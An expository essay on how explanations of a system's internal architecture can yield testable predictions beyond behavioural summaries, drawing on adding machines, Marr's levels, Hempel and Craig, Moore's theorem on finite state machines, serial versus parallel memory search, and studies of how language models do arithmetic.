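# When explaining a system by its internal architecture yields testable predictions

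## What an architectural explanation claims

An architectural explanation accounts for what a system does by describing how it is organised internally. Psychologists use such explanations for memory and reasoning, neuroscientists use them for vision, and AI researchers now use them for the answers of language models. Some yield predictions that nobody could have made from past behaviour alone, while others only redescribe that behaviour in terms of internal parts and make no testable predictions.

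Behaviour is what an observer can record from outside a system, including its inputs, its outputs and, if measured, the time between them. Architecture is the system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts connect and pass information. The internal state is the set of values those parts hold at a given moment. Together with the next input, it determines the next output or its probabilities. A behavioural summary is a rule or table that fits the recorded behaviour without describing the system's internals.

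In *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, the psychologists Palmer and Kimchi call the behavioural summary a mapping theory, because it specifies which output goes with which input but not how the system gets from one to the other. For a small task, such as naming the capital letters in one typeface, the theory can be a list of 26 pairs. A process model also splits the whole operation into simpler ones and specifies the order in which information flows between them. It therefore makes a claim about how the system works inside, which could be false even if every pair on the list is correct.

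### Two devices that add

Two sealed boxes can add two-digit numbers in different ways. The table device stores 10,000 sums, one for each pair of numbers from 00 to 99. When a user enters 47 and 38, it looks up the entry for that pair and shows 85. The carrying device stores no sums of two-digit numbers. It adds 7 and 8, writes 5, puts a 1 in a carry store, then adds 4, 3 and the stored 1 and writes 8. Its digit adder may be a small table of 100 single-digit sums, as in a computer IBM sold from 1959. Both devices may therefore use tables, but they differ in what they store and how they use it.

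The boxes agree on every two-digit sum, so a printout of the 10,000 answers summarises the behaviour of both. The table device also stores these 10,000 lines as a part that someone could damage or replace, and its answers depend on that part. The printout only records outputs, although it is easy to mistake for a description of the table device because it contains the same lines.

If the next input is 347 + 231, the table device has no entry for the pair, and its builder would have to store a million sums to cover all numbers up to 999. The carrying device repeats its column step once more and shows 578. This prediction also assumes that the device can repeat the step as often as the numbers require. A carrying device with room for only two columns would fail too, for a reason unrelated to how it carries.

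The time each device takes can also distinguish them, but again only if the explanation specifies which operations take time. Suppose the carrying device spends one step on each column and an extra step whenever it has to carry. Then 52 + 23 takes two steps, 38 + 26 takes three and 67 + 58 takes four, while the table device takes equally long on all of them. But a builder could also make the carrying device add the contents of the carry store in every column, even when it holds zero, and then its times would not vary either. Palmer and Kimchi make it a general assumption of process models that an operation cannot deliver its output until its input has arrived and some further time has passed.

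People take longer and make more errors when a sum needs a carry. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of the brain activity behind multi-digit addition, cites repeated findings of this effect, and *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* lists demonstrations in children, adolescents, and younger and older adults. The effect counts against a lookup table whose entries are all equally quick to retrieve. It doesn't show that people work like the carrying device, since people of all ages also retrieve answers from memory, count, or transform a problem into an easier one, according to the review *Looking into the Calculating Mind*.

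The two devices differ most clearly when they are damaged. If the table device loses its entry for 47 + 38, it gets that one sum wrong but still gets 47 + 37 right. If the other device's carry store sticks at zero, 47 + 38 comes out as 75, and every other sum with a carry is also missing a 1 in the next column. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to nine or less, so 55 × 55 = 3,025 of the 10,000 two-digit sums need no carry and still come out right.

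| Damage | Wrong answers among the 10,000 sums |
|---|---|
| Table device loses one entry | 1 |
| Table device loses every entry whose first number is 47 | 100 |
| Carrying device reads 7 + 8 as 14 | 199 |
| Carrying device's carry store sticks at 0 | 6,975 |

The location of the errors is more informative than their number. Misreading 7 + 8 causes an error in every sum with a 7 above an 8, whether in the units or the tens. No single fault in a table of whole sums would naturally produce that pattern, although someone could always defend the table explanation by proposing 199 separate faults.

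### What a state is

A lamp with a pull cord gives light on one pull and dark on the next. Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, uses it to show why a list of inputs and outputs sometimes cannot describe a device at all. The input never varies and the output does, so the output must also depend on some changing condition inside. A finite state machine makes this exact. It has a finite set of inputs, outputs and states, and a function f that takes an input i and the present state s and returns an output a and the next state s′:

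f(i, s) = (a, s′)

The lamp's whole function is f(pull, off) = (light, on) and f(pull, on) = (dark, off). The state records only the part of the past that affects what the lamp does next, so a lamp that started dark is in the same state after one pull as after 1,001. Palmer and Kimchi describe minds in the same terms, with information embodied in the states of a physical system and operations in its changes of state.

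The carrying device also has a state. In the tens column of 47 + 38, it receives 4 and 3 and writes 8. In the tens column of 42 + 33, it receives the same digits but writes 7, because the carry store no longer holds a 1. Someone who sees only finished sums will never notice this state, because the device clears the store before each new sum. If a fault stops the clearing, 67 + 58 leaves a 1 behind, and 52 + 23 then comes out as 76. An observer who knows the architecture and the fault but missed the previous sum cannot say whether the device will answer 75 or 76. Anyone forecasting a system whose state they cannot observe faces the same problem.

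### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr provided the standard way of sorting explanations of this kind. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, he distinguishes three levels and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level, which he calls computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from input to output. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or 100101, and a procedure that is easy in one notation may be much harder in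 another. The bottom level is the physical material, which can differ even when the procedure is the same. A child who adds from right to left may follow the same procedure as the transistors in the register, and Marr mentions a computer made from a wooden construction toy that plays noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm.

For two-digit numbers, then, the table device and the carrying device are the same at the top level and different at the middle level. Either could be made of any material. Errors are evidence mostly about the middle level, because different algorithms, in Marr's words, "fail in radically different ways" when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information. Mainly because of perceptual experiments, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but they kept their account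 of what the brain was computing.

It is less obvious at which level architecture belongs. Marr put "the detailed computer architecture" at the bottom, with the hardware. Six years earlier, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had used four levels, with mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories on their own level between the algorithm and the basic components. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, place the architecture of the mind at the middle level, as a division of the cognitive system into interacting subfunctions. They add that a theory confined to the top level cannot be related directly to response times, because it leaves out how the system carries out its task.

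Some of this disagreement is only about labels. In *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, Varma (2014) says that psychologists who propose an architecture specify basic representations, basic operators that transform them, and a control structure that schedules the operators. For the carrying device, these are digits, single-digit addition with a carry, and the rule of working from right to left. All three describe procedure rather than hardware such as transistors. Architecture in the sense of parts, jobs and connections therefore belongs at Marr's middle level and extends partway towards the mechanisms level in his 1976 account, but doesn't include the physical material.

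### Design, learned mechanism and present state

Cooper and Peebles also observe that a cognitive architecture does not normally determine how the system will carry out a particular task. In a system that learns, it leaves a lot undetermined. "The architecture of the system" can then refer to the general design its builders chose or to the mechanism that one trained system has acquired, and people often extend the term to the system's current state. A claim about one of these may be right while a claim about another is wrong.

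Language models that add show all three. Their general design is the transformer, a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers, after a tokeniser has cut the text into chunks called tokens. GPT-5's tokeniser cuts a string of digits into threes from the left, so 12345678 reaches the network as 123, 456 and 78. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models, most of them from 2025, 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. A common mistake was to misalign the numbers, typically by three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and by one place for Google's Gemini and Gemma models. Bie and colleagues suggest the size of the digit tokens as the likely explanation for these patterns. Explaining a pattern already in the data is weaker than predicting it beforehand, but they can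 also point to earlier work in which grouping the digits from the right made GPT-4 more accurate.

The transformer design doesn't determine whether a given model resembles the carrying device or the table device, because that depends on what the model has learned. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites a demonstration that a transformer with only two layers can learn to sum columns and manage carries. It asks whether LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta, does something similar or relies on a complicated store of patterns. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that the language models it examines use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, where a circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that carries out one computation. This proposal is specific enough to test. While a model works on 347 + 231 = 578, an experimenter can overwrite the activity of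 the units circuit with its activity from 347 + 415 = 762. An answer of 572 would mean that the circuit supplies only the digit 2, while 582 would mean that it also passes on the carry.

A model's present state, unlike its design and learned mechanism, changes from one sum to the next. It consists of activations, the numbers the model's units hold while it processes a particular text. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines these activations. At a given position in the answer, they fall into regions according to the digit, and within each region they separate further by the carry from the column to the right.

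The errors that Bie and colleagues collected show that knowing a mechanism's regularities may not be enough to predict a single case. Most of the errors were of two types. In one, the model misaligned the numbers. In the other, the close carry error, it carried although the column added up to only 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together the two types account for 87.9 percent of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent of those of GPT-5. These errors don't establish that the models perform long addition internally, since a quite different mechanism might also fail most often near the boundary between 9 and 10. The close carry errors seem largely independent, each occurring with some probability p, so a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, a sum with twenty close carries would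 come out right about 82 percent of the time. The formula predicts how often such sums fail, but predicting which ones will fail requires other information.

### The order of the work

If someone hands over a sealed adder that has answered fifty two-digit sums correctly and explains that it carries, the tester first works out which answers, times or errors that explanation rules out. The tester then identifies other architectures that would have given the same fifty answers, most obviously the table device, and only then derives predictions, because a prediction that both architectures share cannot decide between them. To test a prediction, the tester enters a three-digit sum, or opens the box and jams the carry store. If the answer is not the predicted one, the tester still has to find out why. The adder may not carry, it may carry correctly but have room for only two columns, or it may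 have started with a 1 left over from the previous sum.

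## Checking that the explanation says more than the behaviour

Some explanations rule out almost nothing. At the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He replies that opium contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. Philosophers have since used "dormitive virtue" for an inner cause that only renames the behaviour.

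The doctor's answer has some content. It puts the cause in the opium rather than in the warm room or the patient's tiredness, so it would be false if people slept just as well after a dummy pill. But anyone who had watched opium at work already knew that much. A pharmacologist who says that opium contains morphine, which acts on particular receptors in the nervous system, makes a claim that could be wrong in more ways. If it is right, a drug that blocks those receptors should wake a patient who has had too much opium, and naloxone does.

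### The case against inner causes

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner objected to explaining behaviour by inner causes, even real ones. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he described a chain of three links in which an experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If deprivation determines the thirst and thirst determines the drinking, then a law connects deprivation to drinking directly. The experimenter can control the deprivation and measure the drinking, but can neither control nor measure the thirst. Skinner concluded that psychologists who skipped the middle link would avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions".

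The philosopher Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned this into an argument against every theory that mentions unobserved things:

1. A theory's terms for unobserved things either serve their purpose or they don't.
2. If they don't, the theory has no need of them.
3. Their purpose is to establish definite connections between things that people can observe.
4. If they do establish such connections, a law linking the observable start to the observable end could replace them.
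5. So the theory has no need of them in that case either.

Some hidden quantities can easily be replaced with measurable ones. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Hempel treats specific gravity as a hidden quantity for the sake of the example, then replaces it with "weight divided by volume", which leaves the law's predictions unchanged.

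Few inner parts have a definition like that. Craig's theorem, which the logician William Craig published in 1953, covers the rest. It applies to any theory in formal logic whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise and whose vocabulary is divided into observational terms and all others. For every such theory, there is a second theory, also with mechanically recognisable axioms, that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational theorems.

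A machine lists the original theory's observational theorems. The new theory's axioms are these theorems, with the nth repeated n times and joined by "and". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, someone counts the repetitions, runs the list that far and compares the repeated sentence with the theorem at that position. For the carrying device, one axiom is that 47 and 38 produce 85 and another is that 347 and 231 produce 578. There are infinitely many such axioms, and none of them mentions a carry store.

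### What the replacement loses

The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made a related point about memory in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his example, a visitor sees a friend's dog run to a corner and cringe as a car goes past, and the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The visitor might then say that the dog has a memory, but Ashby warns against treating memory as something the dog has in the way it might have a patch of black hair. An observer who could see the dog's whole present state would not need to mention the accident. Ashby argues that observers refer to memory when they cannot see part of a system and must use its past to make up for the missing information.

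If the starting state of a finite state machine is known, a complete input history can replace the internal state exactly. The function f determines the present state from the starting state and every input since, and therefore also determines the next output.

Listing a device's response to every possible history of inputs can take a very long table. If the device receives one of two inputs at each step, there are 1,048,576 possible histories of twenty steps. If it has two internal states, a table that uses them needs only four entries, one for each pair of input and state. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence defended inner variables on similar grounds, arguing that the function from past conditions to present response would be too complicated for anyone to think of all at once. Hempel counts this as a practical advantage, and he is right that it doesn't make inner variables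 logically necessary, since a behaviourist could in principle still use the longer table.

Missing history is a more serious problem. If nobody wrote down the faulty carrying device's last sum, we can't forecast from the history, but someone who knows the architecture can open the box and read the carry store. If a knock flips the store from 0 to 1, a forecast from even a complete history will be wrong, because a history of inputs can replace the state only if nothing except the inputs changes the state. A behaviourist could count the knock as an input, but the record would then have to include every knock that matters, and deciding which ones matter requires some knowledge of what is in the box.

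The psychologist Clark Hull had a more philosophical objection. His theory gave each animal a habit strength, an inner quantity that carries the after-effects of earlier training, and he found it hard to believe that a stimulus could act directly on behaviour long after it had ended. Hempel thinks this sounds somewhat metaphysical but sees a sensible point behind it. Laws that link events across a gap in time tend to have a narrow scope and many exceptions, and assumptions about hidden entities can often account for those exceptions.

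The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued that a theory whose terms all have observational definitions cannot extend to new situations. If "temperature" means the reading on a mercury thermometer, it has no meaning below the freezing point of mercury. Hempel was not convinced, because scientists can change the definition without any logical error when they study colder things. He accepted only that people who think of temperature as something with many possible symptoms are more likely to look for new ones.

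His own example is better. It is a small theory consisting of the claims that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, burns the skin, and catches fire in air above 30°C. Each of these five signs also occurs in other substances, so finding all five doesn't logically imply that a sample is phosphorus. But a chemist who finds them will conclude that it probably is. Craig's method cannot reproduce that reasoning. No observation can be deduced from any other in this theory, so its observational theorems are all truths of logic, and the replacement theory that the method produces has no empirical content.

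Someone could add the rule that things with these five signs usually catch fire, but they would need either the phosphorus theory or a record of many burnt samples to have a reason for adding it. Likewise, Craig's procedure can produce the endless list of sums only from a finished theory of the carrying device. Hempel concludes that the dilemma rests on the false premise that theories serve only to deduce some observations from others. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* documents that Hempel later called the account of theories behind the essay "misleading in several respects", though "not strictly untenable". That account treats a theory as a formal system tied to observation by separate rules, and Craig's theorem applies only if something like it is assumed.

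A behavioural summary can still be the better tool. *A note on judging explanations*, a forum comment about explaining what a robot does, favours a simpler algorithm with the same effects over the one the robot really runs, because the simpler one predicts the robot more efficiently. This is reasonable for someone who only cares about inputs on which the two agree. But having the same effects means agreeing on every input, and records of past behaviour cannot establish that the two agree on inputs nobody has tried.

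### What the explanation forbids

Hempel's dilemma compares a theory with the complete list of its own observable consequences. Nobody has such a list for a brain or a language model. We only have a summary of the behaviour recorded so far, and an architectural explanation should be able to improve on that. We can test whether it does by looking for outcomes that are consistent with the summary but that the explanation rules out.

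Skinner's own example, thirst, can pass this check. In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller considered three ways of making a rat thirsty: withholding water, feeding it dry food and injecting it with salt solution. He also considered three measures of the effect: how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, and how much bitter quinine in the water stops it drinking. A behavioural summary needs nine relations, one for each pair of treatment and measure, and they can take any form. If all three treatments act through a single thirst variable, six relations are enough, and they limit which results can occur together. If one treatment makes rats drink more than another does, it must not also make them press the lever more slowly. If it did, the result could be added to the behavioural summary, but the single-variable explanation would be wrong.

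To pass this check, an explanation must do more than imply the known facts. Hempel constructs a mock theory of learning from the axioms of a non-Euclidean geometry and one extra sentence stating that if these axioms hold, so do the established generalisations about learning. The theory implies all of those generalisations, but the geometry rules out nothing about learning that they don't already rule out.

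Many theories have free parameters, numbers that a theorist adjusts until the theory matches the data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close match alone reveals very little. Readers also need to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any of them was likely to begin with.

Suppose a theory of addition has two free parameters, a basic time and an extra time per carry, and it fits the average times for sums with no carry, one carry and two carries. The parameters can be set to match any two of the averages exactly, so the only test of the theory is whether the third lies on the line through those two. If each average is uncertain by half a second, the data may not show whether it does. If every plausible theory of addition also predicts that times rise steadily with each carry,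 the fit gives no reason to prefer this one.

Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory in psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits to data and had gone on to produce demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that in the three outside cases everyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory, and that the three psychological cases have various flaws. The answer about Kepler supports their main point but narrows their historical claim to fits where nobody could say what would have counted as a failure.

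A prediction such as "sums with a carry take longer" gives only a direction, which a theory with no merit has an even chance of getting right. An exact figure rules out far more outcomes, but most exact models of people are wrong in detail. *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes even well-known models such as prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, as gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit reality. Rejecting a model for any numerical error would leave no models in psychology. It is more useful to have an explanation make some outcomes improbable, then record how often its predictions hold.

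### Keeping score

Suppose a summary gives some event a probability of 0.5 on each trial, and an architectural explanation gives it 0.9. Suppose also that the explanation is calibrated, so events to which it gives 0.9 happen nine times in ten. The explanation's gain on each trial, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the summary gave to that outcome.

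When the event happens, the gain is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bit. When it doesn't, the architecture loses 2.32 bits, because it gave that outcome only 0.1. The expected gain per trial is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bit.

An overconfident architectural explanation can predict worse than a coin toss. If it always gives an event a probability of 0.9, but the event happens only 60 percent of the time, its log loss is about 0.42 bits per trial higher than that of a summary that always gives 0.5. The two do equally well when the event happens about 73 percent of the time.

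The same arithmetic gives the penalty for adjusting the explanation after seeing the results. A theorist who tries 16 equally plausible variants of an architecture on the same data and keeps the best one should subtract 4 bits from its score, because picking one variant out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. At an average of 0.53 bit a trial, the architecture's score makes up for the penalty after about eight trials, but eight trials with two misses would add only 0.44 bit in total. Trials run after the choice carry no penalty, because they had no part in it.

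A high score also depends on the quality of the summary. If the event happens nine times in ten under unchanging conditions, anyone who keeps a tally will soon also give it a probability of about 0.9, and the architectural explanation will lose its advantage. It keeps that advantage only when conditions are new or when the event depends on something the tally leaves out.

### Theories made of boxes

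Cognitive psychologists often draw a mental ability as boxes joined by arrows. A diagram of reading might have one box for recognising letters, another for storing known words (the mental lexicon), and a third for turning letters into sounds. Some critics say such diagrams only redescribe the ability. In their view, "the reading system has access to the mental lexicon" is a technical way of saying that the person knows the word.

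Max Coltheart, who has developed and defended such models, replies that mere redescriptions could not have made conflicting predictions. In the 1970s psychologists had two accounts of how readers find a word in the lexicon, either by going straight to it or by searching through the entries in turn. The accounts predicted different results for an experiment that nobody had yet done, and when Coltheart and his colleagues did it in 1977, the results contradicted both. That answers the charge that these theories could never be wrong, but it doesn't quite show that the predictions depended on the boxes, since a plain generalisation about reading speed can also fail its next test. A slightly modified direct-access theory did fit the results, but a modification made after the fact has to be justified in the way just described.

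In *Box-and-arrow explanations need not be more abstract than neuroscientific mechanism descriptions*, the philosophers Datteri and Laudisa (2014) argue that the content of a box diagram is the regular relations it describes between internal components. Their example is a model of movement with two main parts. The first is a feedback controller, which corrects the arm based on the difference between its intended and actual paths. Because sensory feedback arrives late, this controller alone would be too slow or make too many errors. The model therefore adds an inverse model, which converts the intended path directly into a motor command and learns from the errors.

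A single box labelled "motor control" would only rename the behaviour. A diagram with two boxes, an inverse model and a feedback controller, leads to a prediction that could fail. If someone puts on prism glasses that shift the view sideways, their reaching should go wrong, improve with practice, and then go wrong in the opposite direction when the glasses come off, because the inverse model has learned a correction that no longer applies. People show this pattern, whereas a system with only a feedback controller would have learned nothing and should show no after-effect. Datteri and Laudisa admit that the definitions of the two components are rather vague, but they point out that researchers could still use the diagram to search the brain for groups of neurons whose activity stands in the relations it describes. Finding no such groups would have counted against the diagram.

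### Systematicity

People who understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) they used it to argue that thinking works on structured symbols. If the thought that John loves Mary has separate parts for John, for loving and for Mary, then a mind that can form it already has everything it needs to think that Mary loves John. A neural network can be wired to represent either thought without the other, so in their view the network architecture doesn't explain systematicity.

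The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argues in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003) that an architecture of structured symbols allows for a mind that can think "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". A toy grammar shows why. Its sentences consist of a subject, "loves" and an object, but its only subject is "John" and its only object is "Mary". The grammar works on structured symbols, yet it can produce only "John loves Mary". To get both sentences, the theorist has to add that the two names belong to one category that can fill either position. A defender of neural networks can add a matching assumption about connections or training. Neither architecture implies systematicity without an added assumption, so the fact that minds are systematic cannot favour one over the other.

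Any theory needs added assumptions before it predicts anything. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues describe people who do worse at a game after coffee because it makes them jittery. Most people would conclude that the game is a poor measure of alertness and keep the idea that coffee makes people alert. The assumption that the game measures alertness can at least be checked separately, by trying the game on people who are alert for other reasons. Aizawa objects that the added assumption about categories has no support apart from the fact it is supposed to explain.

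*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma: a neural network either fails to behave systematically or succeeds by implementing a symbol system, in which case the network explains nothing by itself. Early networks did badly when researchers trained them on some combinations of simple commands and tested them on others. Many later models based on the transformer have scored well or even perfectly on such tests, some without changes to the standard design. These results refute the testable claim that networks cannot behave systematically. The claim that any successful network must be implementing a symbol system survives, but only because no behaviour could contradict it. It would be testable if its defenders specified what an implementation must look like inside the network, but Millière and Buckner note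 that these requirements are still in dispute.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Describing a language model as only predicting the next token, roughly the next word, does not by itself show that it cannot understand, reason or plan. Critics often argue that it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks a capacity because it can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, and it can still produce harmony. The critics' inference would be valid only with evidence that a system that predicts tokens cannot understand, reason or plan.

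As a statement about outputs, the phrase forbids nothing. By the rules of probability, the probability of any text w₁ … wₙ is a product with one factor per word:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Anything that produces text with definite probabilities can be described as a next-word predictor. The description fits a giant table of stored replies, a program that works out a proof before printing it, and a novelist at a keyboard, even though their architectures are very different.

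*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares two imagined models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone doesn't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and bad on whisking eggs. The paper proposes that language models are also "token network mapping devices" that have learned how words and larger units relate to one another. But unless someone specifies which relations a given model has learned, this label fits almost as many different behaviours as "next token predictor" does. The two imagined models behave differently because they were trained on different material.

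The phrase "next-token prediction" becomes testable when it refers to something definite. It can refer to how developers train a model, by scoring its guess at each token while showing it the correct text up to that point. It can also refer to how a finished model writes, choosing each token based on its own earlier output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates the two and traces a failure on a planning task to the training method rather than to the transformer architecture. If the architecture were the cause, the failure should persist under a different training method, which researchers could test.

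Adding an assumption about the people who wrote the training text can also produce a prediction. If writers never repeat what they have already implied, a sentence that follows logically from the previous one should seldom come next. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes a test for entailment based on this assumption. The models showed the reverse pattern, tending to give logically entailed sentences a higher probability than other sentences. The suggested explanation is that real writers are deliberately redundant in some contexts. Without the assumption about writers, the statement that a model predicts the next word is consistent with either result.

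## Looking for other architectures that fit the same behaviour

An architectural explanation can rule out many behaviours and still have a rival that rules out the same ones. If an adder carries correctly, it will not give 75 for 47 + 38, but neither will an adder that looks the sum up in an intact table. As long as every recorded sum has two digits, the record supports both explanations equally.

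An architecture is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if that evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives. Statisticians use the same word for the parameters of a model. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and every output is six times the input. The data fix the product ab at 6 but are consistent with both 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. More inputs and outputs won't help, but a measurement between the two multiplications would.

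### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked how much an experimenter can learn about an unknown finite state machine by entering inputs and recording outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine among all possible machines, even if the experimenter can try different inputs on several identical copies. For any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart.

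Such a machine is easy to build. Suppose the carrying device has answered fifty sums correctly. The rival has the same mechanism plus a counter with 51 settings, which moves up by one after each sum. Once the counter reaches its last setting, it stays there and the box shows 0 whatever the user enters. The two boxes agree on all fifty sums and differ on the next. Entering a fifty-first sum can eliminate this rival, but not one whose counter has 52 settings.

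Fields (2012) points out in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. He adds that scientists can still build and test a model of the machine. Under Moore's theorem, they just can't treat the model as complete.

Many machines have states they rarely enter. One example is a combination lock with two buttons and a bulb that lights only after one particular sequence of twenty presses. The lock needs twenty states, one for each number of correct presses so far, from 0 to 19. No sequence shorter than twenty presses can distinguish it from a box with the same buttons and a bulb that never lights.

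The problem is finite if the tester can reset the machine before each trial and knows that it has at most n states. If two such machines can respond differently after a reset, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. The proof first groups the states of both machines by their outputs for every single input. It then repeatedly splits any group in which the same input leads two members into different groups. The first grouping either has at least two groups or never needs splitting, and each later round adds at least one group or ends the process. Since there are at most 2n states, at most 2n − 1 groupings are needed, and each accounts for one more input.

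A tester who tries every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs will therefore know the machine's behaviour completely. For two buttons and at most five states, that means 512 sequences of nine presses. For at most twenty states, it means about 550 billion sequences of 39 presses. The limit n also has to come from somewhere other than the inputs and outputs, for example from opening the box and counting its parts. (Moore's paper also contains a separate result, about experimenters who know a machine's design but not the state it started in.)

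### The machine that behaviour does fix

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't reveal every internal state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a simple example with two machines. One has a single state, in which it outputs 0 and stays where it is. The other has two states, each of which outputs 0 and leads back to itself. Both always output 0, so no sequence of inputs can distinguish them.

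Two states are equivalent if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging all equivalent states gives the minimal machine, the smallest one with that behaviour. Calude and colleagues prove that it is unique except for the names of its states. Anyone who knows a machine's behaviour completely can therefore work out its minimal machine, and learn from it the minimum number of distinguishable states that the machine's internals must be able to hold.

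A system may have more internal states than the minimal machine that reproduces its behaviour. The minimal machine for a pull-cord lamp has two states, on and off, but the switch inside might be a ratchet wheel with four positions that give light, dark, light and dark in turn. Positions one and three are equivalent, as are two and four. Opening the lamp would reveal all four positions, and if one contact breaks, the lamp may fail on every fourth pull, which would not happen with a simple two-position switch.

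For the two adders, the minimal machine is even less informative. If a whole two-digit sum counts as one input and each device clears itself afterwards, the table device and the carrying device have the same one-state minimal machine. Breaking the calculation into steps would reveal the difference, but a record of finished sums omits those steps. Calude and colleagues also describe two ten-state machines that have the same minimal machine and can reproduce each other's responses exactly. Neither copies the other's internal workings, because no matching of their states preserves all the transitions in either direction.

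### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists faced a similar problem with memory search. In 1966 Saul Sternberg gave people a short list of digits to remember, then showed them a digit and asked whether it was on the list. Response times rose almost linearly with the length of the list. Sternberg concluded that people compare the digit with the remembered ones serially (one at a time) rather than in parallel (all at once).

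A parallel system can produce the same straight line. Suppose the time a comparison takes follows an exponential distribution with rate v. The probability that the comparison is still running after time t is then e^(−vt), and it takes 1/v on average. A comparison that is still running has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond however long it has already run. In a serial system that works at rate v, the average time between completions is therefore 1/v, and n items take n/v on average.

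Now let a parallel system have the same fixed capacity v and share it equally among the unfinished items. When k items are unfinished, each runs at rate v/k. If they run independently, the probability that none of them has finished after time t is

(e^(−vt/k))^k = e^(−vt).

The next completion therefore arrives at rate v, whatever k is. When an item finishes, the remaining k − 1 items share the capacity at rate v/(k − 1) each. Because processing times are exponential, the time already spent on those items makes no difference, and the gap until the next completion also has rate v. Every gap has the same distribution as in the serial system, and so does the total processing time.

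If v is 25 items a second, a serial system takes 40 milliseconds per item on average. A parallel system that starts on four items at once would need an average of 160 milliseconds for each at its initial rate, but the first of the four to finish also takes 40 milliseconds on average. The order in which items finish doesn't distinguish the systems either if the serial system chooses its next item at random. If the serial system favours certain items, the parallel system can match it by giving those items a larger share of its capacity.

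| Items | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, full rate for every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

The last column shows average times for a parallel system in which every item keeps the full rate of 25 a second, however many others are running. Its times also rise, because the slowest of four items usually takes longer than the slowest of two, but they rise by less with each extra item. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, credits Sternberg with ruling out this class of parallel models. The straight line could not rule out parallel models with limited capacity, and psychologists were slow to notice this. Within a few years, Townsend and others published parallel models that produced straight lines, yet in 1990 he still pointed to recent work that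 treated a rising line as evidence of serial processing.

Some researchers acknowledged that a parallel system can mimic a serial one but preferred the serial account as simpler. Townsend doubts that it is. After practice, people's search times sometimes hardly rise with the number of items, as if the items no longer competed for capacity. A parallel system needs only more capacity to produce this change, while a serial system has to become parallel. He also warns that if researchers call a process serial merely by convention, their successors will soon take it as fact.

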